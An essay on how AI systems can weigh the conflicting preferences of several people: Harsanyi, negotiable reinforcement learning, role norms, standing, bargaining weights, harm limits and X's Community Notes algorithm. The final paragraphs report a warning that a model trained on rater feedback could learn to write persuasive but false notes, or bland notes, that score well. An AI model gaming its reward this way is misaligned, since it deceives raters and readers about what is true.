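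Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. A person who had an equal chance of being anyone in the group and maximised expected utility would choose the outcome with the highest average utility. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but concluded that they would protect the worst-off. Neuman (2026) points out in *Justice After Identity* that the answer depends on further assumptions about risk and about comparing people's welfare.

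A weighted sum reflects how strongly people feel, and if the weights are positive, any change that benefits everyone increases it. The main objection is that many small gains can outweigh a severe loss to one person. Neuman adds that a discriminatory policy might have strong public support and still be unjust. A defender of the weighted sum can give vulnerable people more weight or exclude prejudiced preferences, but would need a reason from outside the theorem to do either.

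### Owners who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies what happens when they don't. Its motivating examples are two nations deciding whether to share a powerful AI system and a couple buying a household robot. If the partners can't agree on what the machine should do, they may buy separate machines that work against each other.

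*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) illustrates the problem with a cake. Alice and Bob each value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 percent sure their robot's camera will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90 percent sure the tint will be green. A robot that gave them fixed, equal weights would always split the cake, because $20 + 20$ is more than 30. But both would rather have a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if the tint is red and to Bob if it is green, since each then expects $0.9 \times 30 = 27$ rather than 20.

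The general result is that an efficient policy must use each owner's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that owner, and must shift weight towards whoever predicted better. If owner $j$ starts with weight $w_j$ and gave probability $P_j(h)$ to what the machine has since observed, the new weight is

$$\frac{w_j P_j(h)}{\sum_k w_k P_k(h)}.$$

Suppose two owners start with equal weights, and something happens that one had given a probability of 80 percent and the other 20 percent. Their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After a second observation like the first, they become about 0.94 and 0.06. If the owners always agree about probabilities, the weights never change, and the result reduces to Harsanyi's fixed sum.

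Desai and colleagues tested this with a simulated machine crossing a frozen lake. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every step would go as planned. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed one step in five would slip. The machine set off towards goal 2, but after eight steps without a slip it turned towards goal 1. On a lake that was slippery, the machine slipped on its first step, and the owner who had ruled out slips lost all influence at once.

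Such a policy is efficient only when judged by what the owners expect before the machine starts. Alice and Bob both expect 27 from their bet, but they can't both be right about the tint. Whatever the camera shows, one will get 30 and the other nothing, so their total will be 30 instead of the 40 they would have had from sharing. Desai and colleagues also acknowledge that an owner who is losing may be tempted to stop cooperating.

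If Alice and Bob are both informed, a good defense of their bet is that they chose it freely and might not have agreed to share a robot without it. This defense is much weaker when the robot's decisions affect people who never agreed to any bet, such as their children. Critch also assumes that both owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but people who bargain often learn from each other.

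The shifting weights can mislead anyone who later tries to infer values from the robot's behaviour. After a red tint, the robot gives Alice a weight of 0.9. An observer who didn't know about the bet might conclude that Alice had always been the more powerful owner.

### Standards for the system's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not combine the members' preferences. They argue that people who want different things can still agree on how a system in a given role should behave. The library's three members might agree that a grants assistant should report running costs honestly and present every eligible option, although they would spend the money differently.

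Preference data can hide such agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that common training methods don't separate a person's judgement about a particular norm from their overall preferences. The treasurer may want longer hours and still think that a good report should state their cost clearly. If the treasurer then rates a report highly because it recommends longer hours, the developer can't tell from the rating whether the report was also good.

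But the stakeholders negotiate from unequal positions. If the chair can veto the purchase of the assistant, the others may have to accept a rule that the assistant lists the chair's favourite option first. That norm would still reflect the chair's bargaining power. Roles can also leave the main question unanswered, because a duty to report honestly doesn't determine what to buy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people can at least read and challenge a written norm, unlike a weight hidden in a reward model. An adviser's role may also include leaving the final choice to the committee. Role norms are therefore a good target for the library's assistant. They are less complete for a system that must act by itself, such as one that allocates kidneys, where the norms have to determine whose needs come first.

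### People who left no votes

The committee's decision will affect the library's readers, staff and neighbours, so a system could serve all of them. This target directly addresses the main gap in the committee's records, which is that most of these people had no part in making them.

It also requires decisions that can't be derived from data. Baum (2020) argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for an AI to discover, so designers have to decide whose views count ("standing"), how to measure them and how to combine them. For the library, the question of standing includes whether to count children who can't yet read and people who would visit only if the building had step-free access. Designers must make these decisions before the system starts learning, because its data depend on them.

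Even a good answer to these questions gives people a reason to manipulate the result. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that they could try to change society itself, for example through fertility policy or genocide. Baum suggests using ethics to distinguish good influences from bad ones and governance to act on the distinction. Baum also considers abandoning social choice, but a system built on another ethical theory would still have to determine whose interests count.

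Bachmann and colleagues propose that advocacy groups or public bodies could speak for people who lack the expertise to take part. They also accept that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development, and would set those weights democratically, perhaps through a council that deliberates with expert advice. Somebody still has to choose the council, but the proposal makes that decision public, which is an improvement on leaving it to a developer's choice of dataset.

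### Reasons behind preferences

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that even a perfect record of everyone's preferences would leave out too much. For example, someone who puts career before relationships makes the same choices whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others. More is lost as the information passes through institutions. A person's wish for connection becomes an engagement score for a recommendation system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market.

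"Full-Stack Alignment: Co-Aligning AI and Institutions with Thick Models of Value" proposes "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include why people care about something and how their values support one another. It recommends that institutions also use these models, because an AI system that faithfully serves an organisation can still do harm if the organisation's goals are bad.

The reasons behind people's preferences can reveal options that their rankings leave out. Suppose the library's chair wants a children's room because local families have nowhere to read, and the treasurer wants longer hours because people who work during the day can't visit. Their rankings conflict, but both care about access. A children's corner that opens in the evening might suit them better than either plan, but a method that only combined their rankings wouldn't suggest it.

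The approach requires someone to separate values from tastes, fads and addictions, which could become a way to overrule people for their own good. Edelman and colleagues reply that their models would limit what can count as a value without deciding which values anyone should hold, much as grammar limits what counts as a sentence. They add that other methods already depend on a theory of value, because nobody can ask about every comparison, so someone has to choose the questions.

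The practical objection is harder to answer. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. The library could use the idea now by asking members for their reasons, but it would not yet have a tested method for training a system on the answers.

### Whether to inherit bargaining weights

Every target so far except copying requires someone to decide how much each person counts, whether in a formula or in a negotiation. Developers could use the bargaining weights they find. One reason to do so is that strong members might refuse a system that takes power away from them, and then, as Critch warns, there may be no shared system. Changing the weights also gives power to whoever chooses the new ones. Some inequality is also justified. For example, the Chair of the Federal Reserve has to answer to Congress for the committee's decisions, and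 a spouse may give a partner the larger share out of love.

But a bargaining weight measures what people could get rather than what they should have. In the collective model, a change in divorce law can raise a wife's share of the household budget without changing her needs. A baby has no bargaining power, so its needs count only as much as its parents care about them. A system that adopts these weights can also make them more unequal. If a budgeting assistant gives Ben the larger share every month, he can save more, which would leave him in an even stronger position if he and Ana separated.

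The inferred weights may not measure power. The Federal Reserve's non-voting presidents may have looked influential only because everyone had read the same forecasts, and PROGRESA's implied weights may describe values that no official held. If so, a developer who gives an AI these weights is giving it a side effect of the method used to infer them.

A system should use the weights it finds a group gives its members to predict what the group will do, but not as a standard for what to do. An unequal weight needs a justification that the people who lose by it can examine and dispute. That justification can rest on expertise, public accountability or free consent, but not on the fact that those people can't leave or were never asked. When nobody can justify a weight, the people responsible for the system should correct it openly, since a hidden correction would be as hard to dispute as the original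 imbalance.

Low turnout in participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, is a clear case for correction. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, report that only about 6.5 percent of residents voted in Paris in 2023, and that low turnout tends to favour wealthier people. They discuss rules that choose the outcome with the smallest value of

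$$\left(\sum_i d_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $d_i$ is the outcome's distance from what person $i$ wants and $p$ controls the influence of people far from the majority.

Suppose 80 voters want to spend 20 percent of a budget on clinics and 20 voters want to spend 70 percent. The result is 20 percent with $p = 1$ and 30 percent with $p = 2$, and it approaches 45 percent as $p$ grows. Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest an intermediate $p$ to make up for low turnout among poorer residents.

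However, a higher $p$ helps any group with unusual views, whether turnout under-represents it or it really is small. If the 20 voters represent a group that makes up 40 percent of the city, weighting each group by its share of the population is a more direct remedy. With $p = 2$, this gives 40 percent for clinics.

### Choosing the consequences first

Few people could say whether a rater in an AI system's training data should have a weight of 1 or 1.2. They may find it easier to say how much harm the system should be allowed to do to anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues developed a method that derives the system's behaviour from such limits.

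They assume that a system repeatedly chooses between two options and that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the options' features. Let $\alpha$ be the difference in features between the options and $q$ the probability that the system picks the first. The system's impact is

$$\psi = \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha\left(q - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

averaged over the decisions it will face. If the vector $\theta_n$ contains person $n$'s weights on the features, that person's welfare is $\theta_n \cdot \psi$, measured against a system that tosses a coin. The possible impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, so a computer can find the best one within any set of limits by linear optimisation. It can then find a setting of the model that produces this impact, or comes as close to it as desired.

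Suppose a system decides each day whether the library opens in the morning or the evening. Three readers each gain 2 points from an evening opening, and a fourth loses 5. If the system always chooses the evening, each of the three is 1 point better off than with a coin toss, and the fourth is 2.5 points worse off. The group's net gain over the coin toss is 0.5 points, the highest possible. If nobody may be more than 1 point worse off than with the coin toss, the system can choose the evening on at most 70 percent of days, and the net gain falls to 0.2.

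This limit has the same effect as counting the fourth reader 1.2 times as much as each of the others, because $1.2 \times 5 = 3 \times 2$. In general, the method gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below the limit. The library can therefore debate how much harm is acceptable and let the computer calculate the weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the method to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. They compared the highest achievable total welfare with the result of letting a randomly chosen participant decide each question. Nobody can gain by lying under the random rule, but the rule ignores how strongly people feel. In the library example, it would choose the evening on 75 percent of days and achieve half of the possible total welfare.

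| Choices about | Welfare lost under the random rule | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The random rule lost less where majorities were larger. Participants mostly agreed about which features of a kidney patient mattered and whether each counted for or against the patient, but in trolley problems they often disagreed about which way a feature counted.

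If raters never make errors and the questions in training match those in use, ordinary training on human feedback has the same effect on welfare as the random rule, which picks a rater at random for each question. A rater who supplies twice as many comparisons across all kinds of question then counts twice as much. Developers who pool ratings have therefore already weighted the raters, even if they never discussed how.

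In the chatbot data from 2,387 raters, some people did worse than they would have with a coin toss under the random rule, under ordinary training and even when the system maximised total welfare. Limits on harm prevented losses beyond the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and stricter limits lowered it more. Most of this reduction was due to a few people with unusual preferences. A strict limit can therefore give a few people a lot of influence, which may be right if they face serious harm but not if they merely dislike a chatbot's style.

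The results depend on a good list of features. When Wojtowicz and colleagues also allowed utilities to depend on squared features, ignoring the squared terms would have lost at most 4 percent of total welfare in any of the four datasets. The estimates of how each participant's inclusion affected others were much less reliable, and for trolley problems, estimates from two halves of the data had a correlation of only 0.08. The researchers leave open who should set the limits, and acknowledge that whoever sets them gains power.

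### Community Notes

Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, is a working example of a system that corrects the weights it finds. Contributors write notes, other contributors rate them, and an algorithm selects which to publish. X originally used majority rule, but contributors tended to rate notes from their own political side as helpful and those from the other side as unhelpful, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). X therefore switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which favours notes that people with opposing views find helpful.

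Its main component scores a rating as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful, and predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is how generously the user rates. The product $f_u f_n$ is positive when the user and the note share a viewpoint and negative when their viewpoints are opposed. The note's score, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. A note normally needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint $f_n$ between −0.5 and 0.5.

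Suppose each note has 100 raters, 80 with $f_u = 1$ and 20 with $f_u = -1$, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.2 for all of them. Without the real algorithm's adjustments for small numbers of ratings, two notes with equal overall support get very different scores.

| | Larger side | Smaller side | All raters | Score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 100% helpful | 0% helpful | 80% helpful | 0.3 |
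| Bridging note | 80% helpful | 80% helpful | 80% helpful | 0.6 |

In effect, the model averages the two sides instead of the 100 people, so each rater on the smaller side counts four times as much as each rater on the larger one. X chose this correction and published the algorithm, so outsiders can examine it.

There is good evidence that the published notes are useful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In other studies Laprevotte cites, notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62 percent.

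But X publishes only about 9 percent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By the time a note appears, roughly 80 percent of the post's engagement has usually happened, and the programme's gradual introduction reduced overall engagement with misinformation only modestly. Meta, which adopted the algorithm for its own networks, published 6 percent of proposed notes. It decided not to extend its trial to more countries because it considered the system too slow and too easy to manipulate.

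Much of the delay comes from caution about small numbers of ratings. The algorithm treats each note as if it had already received about nine ratings of no helpfulness. With $k$ real ratings, the bridging note in the table would score

$$0.6 \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97},$$

so it would need at least 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Laprevotte found 529,847 unpublished notes that met the main algorithm's other requirements. About a third of them would pass if they received enough further ratings of the same quality, but many had stopped receiving ratings within a day.

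The caution protects against small coordinated groups, though not completely. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. Honest differences between raters can also suppress them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm withheld 1.3 percent of helpful notes when everyone rated everything, but more than 80 percent in a more realistic setting where raters varied a lot in how generously they rated.

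Laprevotte proposes publishing a note when the evidence from its raters is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 75.4 percent of the notes that X had published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did, and 35,945 that X had not. A sample of Community Notes contributors rated these additional notes about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm published. The rule copies the group's past policy in a limited way, so it inherits X's earlier judgements about how much support a note needs.

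Neither rule measures truth directly. An accurate note may never appear if one side refuses to accept it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, points out that bridging also can't correct bias by omission. If nobody writes a note about a false claim, raters have nothing to agree on.

These limits would matter more if developers trained language models on the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, propose this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* and call it reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, and the developer would calculate the draft's likely $i_n$ from those predictions. A language model would then learn to write notes with a high predicted $i_n$. People would still rate every note before publication.

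This would keep more information about who disagrees with whom than pooling anonymous ratings does, and it could produce notes much faster. But Li and colleagues warn that a model could learn to write bland notes that offend nobody, or persuasive but false notes that both sides like. They suggest rewarding new styles of note to prevent blandness, and having AI systems argue for and against a note to help raters find errors. Raters would still have to recognise false notes, which Li and colleagues expect to become harder as models get better at assembling convincing evidence for almost any claim.
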